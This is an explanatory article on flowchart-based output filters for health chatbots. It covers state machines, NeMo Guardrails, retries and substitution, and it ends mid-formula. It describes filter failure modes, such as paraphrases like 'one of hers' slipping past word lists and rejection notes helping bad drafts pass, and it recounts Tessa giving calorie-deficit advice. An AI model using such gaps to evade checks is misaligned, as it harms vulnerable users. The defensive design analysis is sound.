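# Rule-based output filters that check a chatbot's replies against a conversation flowchart and substitute scripted lines

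## What is a flowchart-based output filter, and why would anyone build one?

A flowchart-based output filter is a program that checks a chatbot's replies before the user sees them. The chatbot's language model, a program trained on text, drafts each reply by predicting one piece of text after another. The filter compares the draft with a conversation flowchart, which maps the steps the conversation may take and the rules for moving between them, and with a few content rules that apply at every step. If the draft fits, the filter sends it to the user; otherwise it substitutes a scripted line, a reply that a person wrote in advance.

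An output filter is any check on a chatbot's draft reply before the user sees it. Many filters, such as lists of banned words, don't use a flowchart. A flowchart-based filter tracks the conversation's state, meaning the step it has reached and any facts stored along the way, so it can reject a sentence that would be fine later in the conversation.

In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to join language models to executable rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) call the general arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". They caution that the rules limit what can happen, but a proposal that passes them may still be poor.

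### A sleep-support chatbot

A chatbot for people who sleep badly might follow a flowchart with five steps: greet the user, ask about the problem, screen for dangers such as suicidal thoughts or falling asleep while driving, teach one exercise, and end the conversation. It might also have two rules: it gives no advice on medicines, and it offers no exercise before the screening.

Suppose the conversation has reached the second step, and the user writes that she lies awake until three most nights and has started borrowing her sister's sleeping pills. The model drafts: "That sounds exhausting. How many nights a week does it happen?" The filter passes this reply because it is a question about the problem and contains no medical advice or exercise.

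Suppose the model had drafted this: "That sounds exhausting. Tonight, try breathing in for four counts and out for six." The filter rejects the reply, though most people would call it kind and harmless, because the state holds no record of a screening. The user instead reads a line that someone wrote for this step: "Thank you for telling me. Before we try anything, I need to ask a few questions about your safety." The filter would allow the same breathing exercise after a screening that found nothing worrying, but it would never allow a suggestion to take half a pill.

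Showing the scripted line is called substitution. The developer could instead have chosen regeneration, which means asking the model for another draft. Even in this small case, substitution makes the reply less attentive. The scripted line doesn't mention the sister's pills because its writer could not have known about them, but an attentive listener would have picked up on them. The quality that is reduced is usually called realism, which is how closely the replies resemble those of an attentive partner or, in a training simulator, those of the person the program is playing.

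The filter can also make mistakes. Blocking the harmless question about nights per week would be a false rejection, and letting the user read the model's claim that the sister's pills should be fine for a week or two would be a missed violation. The rejection rate, the share of drafts that the filter rejects, includes both correct and false rejections, so a high rate may mean that the model writes many bad drafts or that the filter is too strict.

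An output filter, strictly speaking, examines only the model's draft, but somebody taking another person's sleeping pills may need a response regardless of what the model drafts. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers. Developers often run separate checks on the same conversation before, during and after generation, which is called layered moderation.

Flowcharts in working systems run longer than five steps. The therapy chatbot in *Structure Matters* (2026) has a list of states that goes up to twelve. One state is only for asking for the user's consent before an exercise. Others are for suggesting the exercise, explaining it and discussing it afterwards, and the conversation loops back if the user wants another. An earlier state gives the user at least four messages of free conversation before the chatbot returns to its program.

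### What a script lacks

The obvious alternative is to have people write every reply, as many developers have done. According to *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), the vast majority of publicly accessible mental-health chatbots still ran on scripts written by psychotherapists, and an earlier review had found that 92.5% of mental-health chatbots relied on decision trees alone. Studies have found that these chatbots reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety, but users complain that they are repetitive and cannot handle open-ended messages.

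There is an unusually candid record of how this worked in Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Its designers, psychologists and psychiatrists at several American universities, wrote eight conversations for young women at risk, on topics such as body image, exercise and bingeing. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how they then reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users.

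The chatbot Tessa asked one user to give up disparaging talk about weight for a month. The user typed "Haha", and Tessa replied "Wonderful!" Another user, asked to name some things to feel good about, wrote about self-hatred and lacking friends or achievements. The script's next line was "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" A third wrote that negative conversations about her body were "only hurting myself", a sensible reflection close to what the exercise was meant to elicit. Her words triggered a crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts and then looped until she gave up.

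The team fixed what it could, mostly by replacing praise with neutral wording. This helped a good deal, and reviewers found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of comments after 10 March 2020. But neutral wording mainly makes a mismatched reply less offensive. When a user gave "Don't eat" as her healthy-eating goal, the original script congratulated her, and the revised one thanked her for thinking about it. Chan and colleagues concede that the new line still did not address her answer. The scripted lines behind an output filter have the same weakness, since their writers also have to guess what the user will say.

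### What a model on its own lacks

A language model can respond to the self-hatred or the joke, but nobody can list in advance what else it will write. Tessa later became the best-known example of this problem.

In 2022 Cass, the company that operated the chatbot Tessa, gave it an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023). In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which offered Tessa to the public, told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline after more than twenty years and turn to the chatbot. In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. It told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a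 day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell published the exchange, and NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving her screenshots.

Accounts of the incident disagree on several points, including whether Tessa ever generated its own replies, which matters most here. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the association about the generative feature, while Rauws said that the change was part of the contract. Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, treat the chatbot as a scripted flow that was never generative. That is hard to reconcile with Rauws's statement, and he was in a position to know and had little reason to invent it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues instead that even the early Tessa was not truly rule-based, because it contained a proprietary AI algorithm. It did, but that algorithm sorted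 users' comments into positive, negative and unsure so that the program could pick a suitable prewritten reply, which gave it much less freedom than composing new ones.

An output filter with a rule against calorie targets and weekly weight-loss figures could have stopped the advice that Maxwell received, and Reddy and Reddy later proposed safety middleware with rules of that sort. It would have worked only if the new feature's answers had passed through it, which depends on how the operator manages changes as much as on the software. In an earlier complaint, from October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity reported that Tessa had told her to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack" such as chips. Rauws said that this text was prewritten, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team behind the original chatbot, denied that her team had written it. If Rauws is right, a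 filter that checks only the model's drafts would have let the line through, because it was part of the script.

An unsupervised model can lose its place in a procedure as well as produce bad content. Handschuh and colleagues had a model apply the rules of made-up intake interviews by itself, with up to 96 questions in each. It reached the right decision in 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions, but in only 31 of 60 with 96 questions. Of the 50 errors, 45 were unsafe. When rules determined each question, and models only phrased it and judged whether the user had answered, all 770 runs were correct.

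The advantage does not always appear. In a telephone-triage test with 14 simulated callers, the model alone at first got 274 of 280 runs right, while the combination got 243. The two performed about equally after the researchers fixed a fault in how the combination judged answers. In both experiments, rules also directed the model before it wrote, so the results are evidence for keeping a long procedure outside the model, but only indirect evidence for checking its drafts afterwards.

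### Where the idea came from

The practice of replacing a chatbot's bad draft with a stock sentence predates today's chatbots. Around 2020, researchers were training open-domain chatbots, which will talk about anything, on huge numbers of online conversations, and the chatbots learned insults as well as small talk. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) described a two-stage remedy. A safety classifier, a second model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it labeled either one unsafe, the chatbot answered "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for talking. In a variant, the chatbot changed the subject to one chosen at random from 1,087 harmless topics. The system then added the stock reply to the conversation history so that the model could continue from it.

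Xu and colleagues recognised that a classifier can spoil the conversation by flagging too many safe replies or let abuse through by flagging too few. They hoped eventually to train safety into the model itself, partly because anyone who downloads an open model can remove a separate filter. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that BlenderBot 3, a later public chatbot, still used a separate safety classifier as a second line of defence and switched to a canned response when the classifier flagged a draft as unsafe.

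These systems had no flowchart. They treated a safe remark as acceptable at any moment, which suits idle chat but would not suit the sleep chatbot. The flowchart came from health counselling, where scripts were the norm. In 2022, *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World*, by Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues, proposed a counselling chatbot that would mix human-written and generated lines, using questions about smoking as its example. Experts would write a cluster of lines for each state. Several language models would generate more candidates, a classifier would remove the harmful ones, and another model would pick the best remaining line, whether human-written or generated. At certain points, such as the end of a state, rules would block the generated candidates so that a human-written line could make the transition.

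In that proposal, scripted lines are considered alongside the drafts, whereas a flowchart-based filter uses a scripted line only when a draft fails the check. Başar and colleagues presented the proposal without test results.

Trials of something similar came soon after. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, report a two-week study from late 2023 in which 160 adults used one of two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot. One version was rule-based. In the other, a language model wrote replies inside a structured program, and software checked every reply for correct format and banned words before the participant saw it. Participants confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem in 98% of cases, compared with 69% for the rule-based version, but were about equally satisfied with both. The researchers reviewed all 2,207 generated replies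 and found none that broke their rules, such as the bans on diagnosis and medical advice.

This is encouraging, but the reviewers belonged to the company's own study team, the models are now several generations old, and the system had other safeguards, including instructions in the prompt and a filter on users' messages. No group used the generative version without the output check, so the trial does not show how much that check contributed.

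More recent work has made the rules stricter and easier to inspect. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians settle four checks for mental-health chatbots. One check, similar to the sleep chatbot's rule on medicines, lets a reply name or explain a medicine but never give a dose or an instruction for taking it. If a reply fails badly enough, the system replaces it with a fallback message. However, the system judges each reply without a record of the conversation's progress, so it could not enforce a rule such as "no exercise before the screening". The fallback messages were also placeholders that nobody evaluated.

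Most developers rely on less strict methods. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 such systems. The most common safeguards were further training on selected material (twelve systems) and careful prompting (nine). Fewer put filters or written rules around the model. Handschuh and colleagues can point to only one demonstration run of the general pattern, in which a model drafts replies and rules decide what is sent, and they say no measurement has yet isolated its effect.

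## How does the filter decide whether a reply fits the flowchart?

The filter reduces the user's message and the model's draft to a few labels, then looks those labels up in a table. A programmer can check the lookup by reading the code. Assigning the labels is much harder because users and language models both write free text, and even a correct table gives unreliable results if the labels are wrong.

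### One turn, step by step

A turn starts when the user sends a message. In outline, the program does this:

```
when the user sends a message:
    label, new_facts = interpret_message(message, history)
    step, facts = update(step, facts, label, new_facts)
    permitted = permitted_types(step, facts)

    draft = language_model(history, message)
    types = interpret_draft(draft)

    for type in types:
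        if type not in permitted:
            return REJECT, type + " not permitted now"
    for rule in content_rules:
        if draft breaks rule:
            return REJECT, rule.name
    return ACCEPT, "no rule broken"
```

The sleep chatbot's user wrote at the second step about her bad nights and her sister's pills. The program labels her message as a description of the problem and records that she has trouble falling asleep and takes someone else's medicine. The conversation stays at the second step because the flowchart requires a number of nights per week and she hasn't given one. At this step, the table permits an acknowledgement, a question about the problem, or an introduction to the safety screening.

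The verdict then depends on the draft:

| Draft | Reply types | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting. How many nights a week does it happen?" | acknowledgement, question about the problem | accept |
| "That sounds exhausting. Tonight, try breathing in for four counts and out for six." | acknowledgement, exercise | reject: exercise not permitted now |
| "Half a pill won't hurt. How many nights a week does it happen?" | acknowledgement, question about the problem | reject: advice on medicines |

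In the last row, the program misclassifies "Half a pill won't hurt" as an acknowledgement, so the draft passes the flowchart check, but the content rule on medicines still catches it.

The filter attaches a reason to each verdict mainly for the developer, who can count which rules cause the most rejections and read the rejected drafts. The program also has to update the state after it replies, and it should record only what the user saw. If it recorded "exercise taught" because of a rejected draft, it would later ask the user how the exercise went, even though she never saw it.

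### The flowchart as a finite-state machine

Computer scientists formalize a flowchart as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states, a starting state, and a rule for moving between states. *DuIVRS-2* (2026) gives a small example from a telephone system that asks merchants about their shops. The machine has four states, s0 to s3, each tied to a question or other purpose. If the merchant confirms the shop's name, the machine moves from s0 to s1. If the merchant then says the shop is temporarily closed, the machine skips s2 and goes to s3, the final state.

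Machines of this kind usually choose the reply as well. The definition in *CLARITY* (2025), which concerns a clinical triage assistant, includes a transition function that gives the next state and an output function that gives the message to send. An output filter keeps the transition function. It has no use for the output function, since the language model writes the reply, and needs a function that gives the permitted types of reply instead. For the sleep chatbot the parts are:

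- *q*, the current step: greet, ask, screen, teach or end, starting at greet.
- *m*, the recorded facts. To keep things short, let *m* hold only the outcome of the screening: none, clear or concern.
- *δ*(*q*, *m*, *l*), the transition function, which gives the new step and facts after a user message with label *l*.
- *P*(*q*, *m*), the set of reply types that the machine permits.
- *τ*(*d*), the set of reply types in draft *d*.
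- *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, the content rules, where *c*ᵢ(*d*) is 1 if the draft breaks rule *i* and 0 if it doesn't.

The filter accepts a draft if and only if

*τ*(*d*) ⊆ *P*(*q*, *m*) and *c*ᵢ(*d*) = 0 for every *i*.

In words, every type of reply in the draft must be on the permitted list, and the draft must break no content rule. The permitted list and the transitions might look like this:

| Step | Permitted reply types | What moves the conversation on |
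|---|---|---|
| Greet | greeting, opening question | any answer |
| Ask | acknowledgement, question about the problem, introduction to the screening | the user has said what is wrong and how often |
| Screen | acknowledgement, screening question | answers about suicidal thoughts and about driving |
| Teach | acknowledgement, question about the exercise, and exercise if *m* is clear | the user has tried the exercise or declined it |
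| End | referral, farewell | nothing |

If the screening finds a concern, the conversation goes straight from the third step to the last, where the chatbot refers the user to a person. The fourth row includes the condition on *m* in case a faulty transition lets someone reach that step without a clear screening.

A draft in which the program recognises no reply type would satisfy the acceptance condition, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The usual fix is to add a type called "other", which the program assigns to any sentence it can't classify and which no step permits.

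Facts can also decide which later steps apply. *INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) studies calls in which an AI agent phones a health insurer to check a patient's drug coverage. If the insurer finds no record of the patient, the questions about coverage and drugs no longer apply. If the plan is inactive, the agent skips only the drug questions. When the insurer's representative volunteers an answer before the agent has asked, the researchers count the information as obtained but the procedure as not followed. The designer of the sleep chatbot must also decide how to treat volunteered answers, such as when a user mentions early on that she doesn't drive. If the transition function accepts them, the chatbot avoids asking a question that will sound inattentive, but it relies on a remark she made for some other purpose.

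### Nested and parallel states

A flat list of states grows quickly. Five steps and three screening outcomes make 15 combinations. If the chatbot must also track whether the user has mentioned medicines (no, yes, or yes with a follow-up), there are 45 combinations, and most of the arrows between them are duplicates.

Statecharts, which the computer scientist David Harel introduced in 1987, are a more compact notation for the same kind of machine. Maraev, Berman and Larsson (2025) explain in *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs* that statecharts add depth, parallel states and broadcast communication. Depth means that a state can contain smaller states. For example, the screening step can contain one state for suicidal thoughts and another for driving, and a ban on exercises attached to the outer state covers both. Parallel states are active at the same time, so the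 designer can draw the five steps, the three screening outcomes and the three medicine values side by side, as 11 boxes instead of 45. Broadcast communication lets an event in one part trigger a change in another. When the user mentions her sister's pills, for instance, the medicine part can signal the screening part to add a question.

Maraev and colleagues illustrate parallel states with a parrot program that repeats whatever it hears. One part listens, another speaks, and a third stores the latest utterance and passes it on. Their fuller system, which answers questions about room bookings, also keeps a stack of open questions. To say where a lecture takes place, it must find out which course and which day the user means. It puts each question it asks on top of the stack and keeps it there until the user answers.

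A stack can hold any number of interruptions, which nesting and parallel states can't do in general. *Never the Number* (2026) proposes one for business queries, where a user may break off a question about sales to ask how many stores of a certain type the city has. The system suspends the original question, deals with the new one and then resumes. In the sleep chatbot, a user in the middle of the screening might ask, "Why do you need to know whether I drive?" The table above permits only acknowledgements and screening questions at that point, so the filter would reject any explanation the model drafted. With a stack, the program can put the user's question on top of the screening, permit an explanation, and then return to the screening.

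These designs are sensible, but little evidence supports them. Maraev and colleagues leave empirical evaluation to future work, and nobody seems to have compared an output filter built on a statechart with one built on a flat list.

### What "rule-based" leaves out

The transition function in *CLARITY* takes as input any possible string of user messages and chat history. The notation represents this input with a single symbol, but a running chatbot needs a way to classify "I nod off at red lights sometimes" as falling asleep while driving or not, and no list of phrases covers every way of saying it. Developers therefore use a classifier or a language model to interpret the input before applying the transition table. The system may still be called "rule-based", although the rules determine only the last step.

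The learned component is unnecessary if the range of inputs is narrow enough. NVIDIA's tutorial *Dialog Rails* contains a greeting flow that recognises exactly two messages, "hi" and "hello". "Good evening" would not match, and the tutorial's next step is to enable a language model for everything the flow doesn't recognise.

The chatbot in *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (2026) leads learners through a scripted conversation about their goals and plans. Its state machine moves forward only when the learner has given the required response. For open-ended answers, a language model decides whether the response is relevant and asks for more if it isn't. The model therefore in effect controls the transitions in those states, even though a diagram of the system would show an ordinary state machine.

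Online shops can check a customer's progress more easily, because much of what matters is already in a log. *User State Verification in Conversational Commerce* (2026), a study on the website of the commerce company Rezolve, reconstructs the customer's state from recorded events and uses fixed rules to compare a chatbot's claims with it. On 90 real sessions, four models with access to the log described the customer's state with 99.5–100% accuracy, though coverage ranged from 84% to 99%. With unconstrained prompts, up to 8.5% of assertions about the state were unsupported. A counselling chatbot has no comparable log, so its only evidence that someone is safe to drive is what she writes.

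Either experts or a language model can write the rules. *RvLLM* (2025) uses the more cautious method, in which experts write them in a small specification language and a program checks each reply against them. In the in-car assistant described below, a language model translates a written policy into rules at the start of a conversation. The program applies those rules the same way every time, including any that the model mistranslated.

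### Five kinds of check

Developers can test a draft in several ways, and most systems use more than one.

| Check | What it can detect | What it tends to get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Required format | missing parts, excessive length, more than one question | anything that depends on meaning |
| Banned words and patterns | doses, calorie figures, named drugs | paraphrases, and harmless uses of a banned word |
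| Similarity to approved sentences | drafts unlike anything the experts approved | small changes that reverse the meaning |
| Trained classifier | reply types with plenty of labelled examples | unusual wording, and types missing from its training |
| Second language model | implied meaning, and fit with the conversation | its own misreadings, which may vary from run to run |

Format and word checks take little computation and always give the same result for the same reply. The generative version of Woebot relied on them for its output check. Developers who build conversational agents on Google Cloud can block phrases or regular expressions (patterns such as "a number followed by mg") in the user's input, the agent's reply or both. But a word list doesn't account for meaning. The sample code in NVIDIA's tutorial *Output Rails* searches for a banned term anywhere in the reply, even inside a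 longer word. A developer who copied it into the sleep chatbot and banned "pill" would also block all advice about pillows. A pattern that matches only whole words fixes this, but it still lets through "one of hers should be fine", which refers to a pill without using the word.

The same tutorial uses both a word list and a second model to check replies. When asked for a sentence containing the word "proprietary", the chatbot drafted one about keeping the company's proprietary information confidential. The second model, which had a list of company policies against offensive or harmful content, passed the draft, but the word list blocked it. NVIDIA treats the block as the intended result, which is correct if the word must never appear. If the aim was to protect trade secrets, the block was a false rejection, because the draft revealed none.

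A similarity check converts each sentence into a list of numbers and measures how close the draft is to sentences experts have approved. It tolerates new wording, which makes it attractive for recognising reply types. It is risky for content rules because sentences with opposite meanings can score as similar. For example, "Please don't take another of those pills tonight" shares nearly all its words with the same sentence without "don't".

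A classifier can learn that difference if its training examples include it. The safety classifiers in Xu and colleagues' chatbots only had to separate safe text from unsafe text, but a flowchart filter needs a label for every reply type, and the developer has to collect examples of each. A second language model needs only a written question, such as "Does this reply suggest an exercise?", and can take the whole conversation into account. However, it requires another model call for each draft, and its answers are harder to predict.

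Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, divide the work between code and a second model, an approach a chatbot developer could copy. Their system, AgentGuardUtil, checks an in-car assistant's drafts, which can contain actions as well as words. One policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. A language model translates this policy into a rule that code can run. If the windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10% open and the draft only turns on the air conditioning, the code lists the two missing closing actions. Before checking the rule, the code works out the car's state after the draft's actions, so a draft that also opened every window to 50% would fail for all four.

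Another 25 checks look up facts in the transcript and earlier results. For instance, if the draft says "I have closed all windows", the code looks for a matching action. Definite findings are final. A second language model may confirm or discard uncertain ones, but it can't add new findings. AgentGuardUtil then returns the draft to the first model for revision, whereas a flowchart filter would substitute a scripted line.

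In a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three tries at each, the system succeeded in 66.7% of tries, against 60.0% for the organisers' baseline. It did best, at 90%, on tasks that tempt an assistant to invent facts or abilities, and worst, at 50%, on ambiguous requests. Bouchekir and colleagues explain this gap by arguing that code can establish that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. That is plausible, but without the baseline's score on each kind of task, it is hard to separate the effect of the checks from the difficulty of the tasks. The checks also slowed the system to 19.2 seconds per turn, against 3.2 for the baseline, which would be a long wait in a conversation about somebody's sleep.

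### NeMo Guardrails

The best-known toolkit for writing such checks as code is NeMo Guardrails, which the chip company NVIDIA released in 2023. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, thought flowcharts and state machines poorly suited to the flexible conversations that people have with language models. They wrote a language called Colang instead, in which a developer describes short stretches of conversation, called flows, and the program follows whichever flow applies. In the 2023 version of Colang, a flow and an output check for the sleep chatbot could look like this:

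```
define flow screening first
  user ask for exercise
  bot ask screening question

define flow check medicine advice
  bot ...
  $blocked = execute check_medicine_terms
  if $blocked
    bot remove last message
    bot inform cannot advise on medicines
```

The line `user ask for exercise` is a canonical form, a short standard phrase for the meaning of a user's message rather than its exact wording. When a message arrives, a language model rewrites it as a canonical form, using the most similar stored examples in its prompt as a guide. If the result matches a flow, the program takes the next step from that flow; otherwise the model proposes a step. The model then writes a reply for that step. The lower flow applies after any reply (`bot ...`). It runs a check written in Python and, if the check finds a problem, replaces the reply with a prepared line.

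NeMo's flows act mainly before the model writes, and its output checks act afterwards. The standard output check in 2023 used a language model to judge whether the reply was "legal, ethical and not harmful to any person". The prompt included the reply but not the state of the conversation, so a breathing exercise offered before the screening would presumably have passed. Developers have to connect the flows to the output checks themselves, which they can do by writing custom checks that use the conversation history.

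Rebedea and colleagues measured how often a model chose the right canonical form for messages from bank customers, which had 77 possible meanings. The best model they report, text-davinci-003, got 77% right with all the stored examples available and 50% with one example per meaning. gpt-3.5-turbo scored only 38%, partly because it invented its own wording for the canonical forms. Its score rose to 73% when the researchers also accepted wording that was close enough in meaning. These models are long obsolete, and current ones would surely do better, but the experiment still shows how much accuracy can depend on seemingly minor choices, such as the number of examples and the threshold for "close enough".

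They also tested the safety checks on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. With a check on the user's message alone, text-davinci-003 blocked 87% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. Adding the output check raised these figures to 97% and 5%. This is one of the few measurements of what an output check adds to an input check, but the sample was small and the output check did not use a flowchart. Following the flows took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call to the model.

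The toolkit has changed a good deal since, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list it at version 0.24.1 in late 2026. One of the main changes is to the form of a check's result. Checks used to return True or False, and programmers had to remember what each value meant for each check. In NVIDIA's own tutorial, True from the language-model check means that the reply is fine, while True from the word list means that the program must block it. The 2023 code could also misread the second model's answer, because it looked for the letters "no" anywhere in it and would have counted "Yes, nothing harmful here" as a no.

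According to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, a check now returns allow, block or transform, and can include a reason and supporting evidence such as a score. Transform means that the check has rewritten the text, for example to remove personal details. After a block, the flow determines which line the user reads, so a developer can write a different scripted line for each step without changing the check.

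The new version also distinguishes a reply that breaks a rule from a check that has crashed. If a check crashes while the chatbot is showing its reply piece by piece, the program blocks the reply. AgentGuardUtil instead ignores crashed checks, so that a faulty check can't block a good draft. Blocking does little harm in a flowchart filter, because the filter always has a scripted line to show instead.

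Parallel flows, which would let a developer track medicines alongside the main conversation, are a feature of Colang 2.0, which is still in beta according to NVIDIA's *Colang Guide*. Colang 1.0, still the default, has no explicit object for the state of a continuing conversation.

### RAVR-S

*RAVR-S*, presented by Pelekhov at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a more detailed checker for therapy conversations. Pelekhov observes that language models write fluent therapeutic replies that often break explicit rules, especially as the patient's condition changes over several turns. The system's verifier scores each candidate reply against 58 typed conditions. With every verdict it produces a "proof object", a list of the conditions satisfied and violated. This list records more than the single reason given by the program above, and a supervisor could use it to see what went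 wrong. The list depends on the verifier reading the reply correctly, so it isn't a proof in the mathematical sense.

The system also tracks a state, but the state describes the patient rather than a step in a flowchart. A separate call to a language model rates the patient's trust, distress and fatigue, each from 0 to 3, which gives 64 possible states. The system drafts three candidate replies, scores each against a prediction of how the patient's state will develop, and picks the best. It can then repair the chosen reply to meet the conditions it violated. In a test on 1,500 single turns, repair raised adherence to the rules by 16.7 percentage points, and one round was enough.

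Pelekhov tested the approach with human judges in two stages. In the first, ten people made 1,440 judgments. RAVR, the version without state tracking, came second, winning 60.7% of its comparisons on average. Self-Refine, in which the model freely criticises and rewrites its own draft, won 73.5%. Drafting three times without a verifier won 34.3%, and the plain model won 31.3%. In the second stage, 20 people with advanced degrees in psychology compared the full system, RAVR-S, with the two strongest rivals on three-turn conversations in which the patient's state mattered. RAVR-S won 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and the judges agreed closely with one another.

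In automated tests on 288 longer conversations across four kinds of therapy, RAVR-S followed its policy every time and kept to the planned course in 90% of cases. It put harmful pressure on the patient in 4.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for Self-Refine.

The jump from second place to near-unanimous preference suggests that tracking the patient's state matters a great deal, but other differences between the stages may have contributed. The second stage used different judges and conversations chosen to be sensitive to state, and the full system picked from three candidates. Pelekhov also created the benchmark for the automated tests. Because RAVR-S repairs replies, none of these results applies directly to a filter that replaces them with scripted lines. A developer of such a filter could most easily borrow the itemised record.

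### Misread drafts and wrong states

A filter with a correct table and correct rules can still go wrong if it misreads the draft or has the wrong state.

Suppose the sleep chatbot is still at the second step and the model drafts, "Have you ever tried slow breathing?" This is a question about the problem, but a classifier that has learned to associate breathing with exercises may label it as an exercise, causing a false rejection. The filter can just as easily accept a draft it should reject. The draft "Many people drift off by counting four in and six out. How many nights a week are you awake?" ends in a permitted question, and a program that assigns one label to the whole draft may miss the exercise at the start. Labelling each sentence separately helps with this example, but not when a single sentence does two things at once.

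A wrong state is harder to notice than a misread draft because every later check can work correctly. During the screening, the user writes, "Sometimes I think it would be easier not to wake up, but that's just the tiredness talking." If the program takes the second half of the sentence as a denial, it records a clear screening and moves to the fourth step. The model drafts a breathing exercise, the program labels it correctly, the table permits it, and the filter passes it. The wrong state also changes what the filter permits for the rest of the conversation, whereas a misread draft affects only one reply.

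Errors in the state seem to carry over to later turns. In *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (2026), one model tracked the state of 96 conversations. It got 77.0% of turns right when it built on its own earlier answers and 83.2% when it was given the correct previous state each time. The share of conversations without errors was 33.3% in both cases, as expected, because correcting earlier states makes no difference until the model makes an error.

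It is also difficult to identify which phase a real conversation has reached. Kulkarni and colleagues gave models transcripts of finished insurance calls, averaging 71 turns. The models judged quite reliably whether each phase of a call had followed the rules when they were given its start and end, but they seldom got every phase of a real call right when they had to find the boundaries themselves. An output filter's task is harder still, because it must place the current turn without access to later ones.

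A program that stores the conversation's state doesn't lose entries, so it is more reliable than having the language model keep track. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 240 conversations in which the user's instructions changed. The model followed 89% of the current instructions at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. When the researchers told it to list the current instructions before answering, it did worse, and its list matched the true one 0.3% of the time. A larger model would keep a better list but could still lose entries.

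Changes of mind cause particular trouble. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models on conversations about services such as bookings, in which users sometimes revised an earlier request. Both the old value and the new one continued to influence the models. Four turns after a change, four of the models depended more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference. In another test, the researchers gave each model pairs of conversations that differed only in a final cue about which of two values was current. The weakest model got both conversations in a pair right 2.7% of the time, and the strongest, with 70 billion parameters, did so 72.1% of the time. The same problem arises when a user of the sleep chatbot first says that she doesn't drive and later mentions driving home from a night shift.

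A program can guard against some of these failures by keeping the official record and treating the model's version as a list of suggested changes. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) describes a counselling system that does this. A language model reads the current state and the last six utterances and writes a new state. Because the model sometimes drops old entries or adds duplicates, a program compares the two versions and merges only the differences into the original. This protects existing entries, but it can't correct an entry that the model based on a misreading, such as a screening marked clear for someone who had just written that it would be easier not to wake up.

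## What happens after a reply is rejected?

When the filter rejects a draft, the user is still waiting for a reply. The program can show a scripted line at once, have the model generate another draft, edit the faulty part, pick a different draft from several, or hand the conversation to a person. Designers can combine these options, for example by allowing one retry before the scripted line.

| Response | Delay | Cost | Predictability |
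|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | almost none | people's time to write and review the lines | high: a person has read every line |
| Regeneration | another draft and another check | another model call for each retry | low: the next draft may fail too |
| Editing | almost none for a deletion, about one draft for a rewrite | little for a deletion, a model call for a rewrite | moderate: most of the draft survives, but the parts may no longer fit together |
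| Another candidate | little, if the model writes the drafts in parallel | several drafts on every turn | low: all the candidates may fail |
| A person | seconds to hours | staff time | depends on the person |

The sleep chatbot's filter rejected this draft at the second step: "That sounds exhausting. Tonight, try breathing in for four counts and out for six." Substituting a scripted line discards both sentences, although nothing was wrong with the sympathetic first one.

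If the system regenerates a reply without giving a reason, it sends the model the same prompt again. This can work because models usually choose their words partly at random, but if the developer has turned the randomness off, the new draft will be much the same. The system can also add a note explaining the rejection, such as "exercise not permitted now; ask about the problem or introduce the screening". The note supplies information the model lacked, but it can also help a bad draft get past the filter. If the note gives the word "pill" as the reason for the rejection, the next draft may recommend "one of hers", which is the same advice without the word.

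Deleting the second sentence leaves "That sounds exhausting", which is harmless but gives the user nothing to answer. The program could then add a scripted question, which would keep the sympathy and follow the flowchart's next step. This requires a label for each sentence, and a deletion can leave a later "After that" with nothing to refer to. A model can instead rewrite the passage, as in Pelekhov's RAVR-S, but the new text needs its own check.

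Some systems generate several candidates before checking the first. AgentGuardUtil, the in-car system by Bouchekir and colleagues, can send the model the same prompt several times when a draft would change something in the car, and keep the set of actions that comes up most often. Voting suits actions because they can be compared exactly, for example by checking whether two drafts close the same windows. Sympathetic replies rarely match word for word, so it would make more sense for a chatbot to use the first candidate that passes.

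### How much a retry helps

Let *r* be the probability that the filter rejects a draft, and suppose that drafts on the same turn fail independently. If the program allows *k* retries, the user sees a scripted line only when all *k* + 1 drafts fail, which has probability

*r*^(*k*+1).

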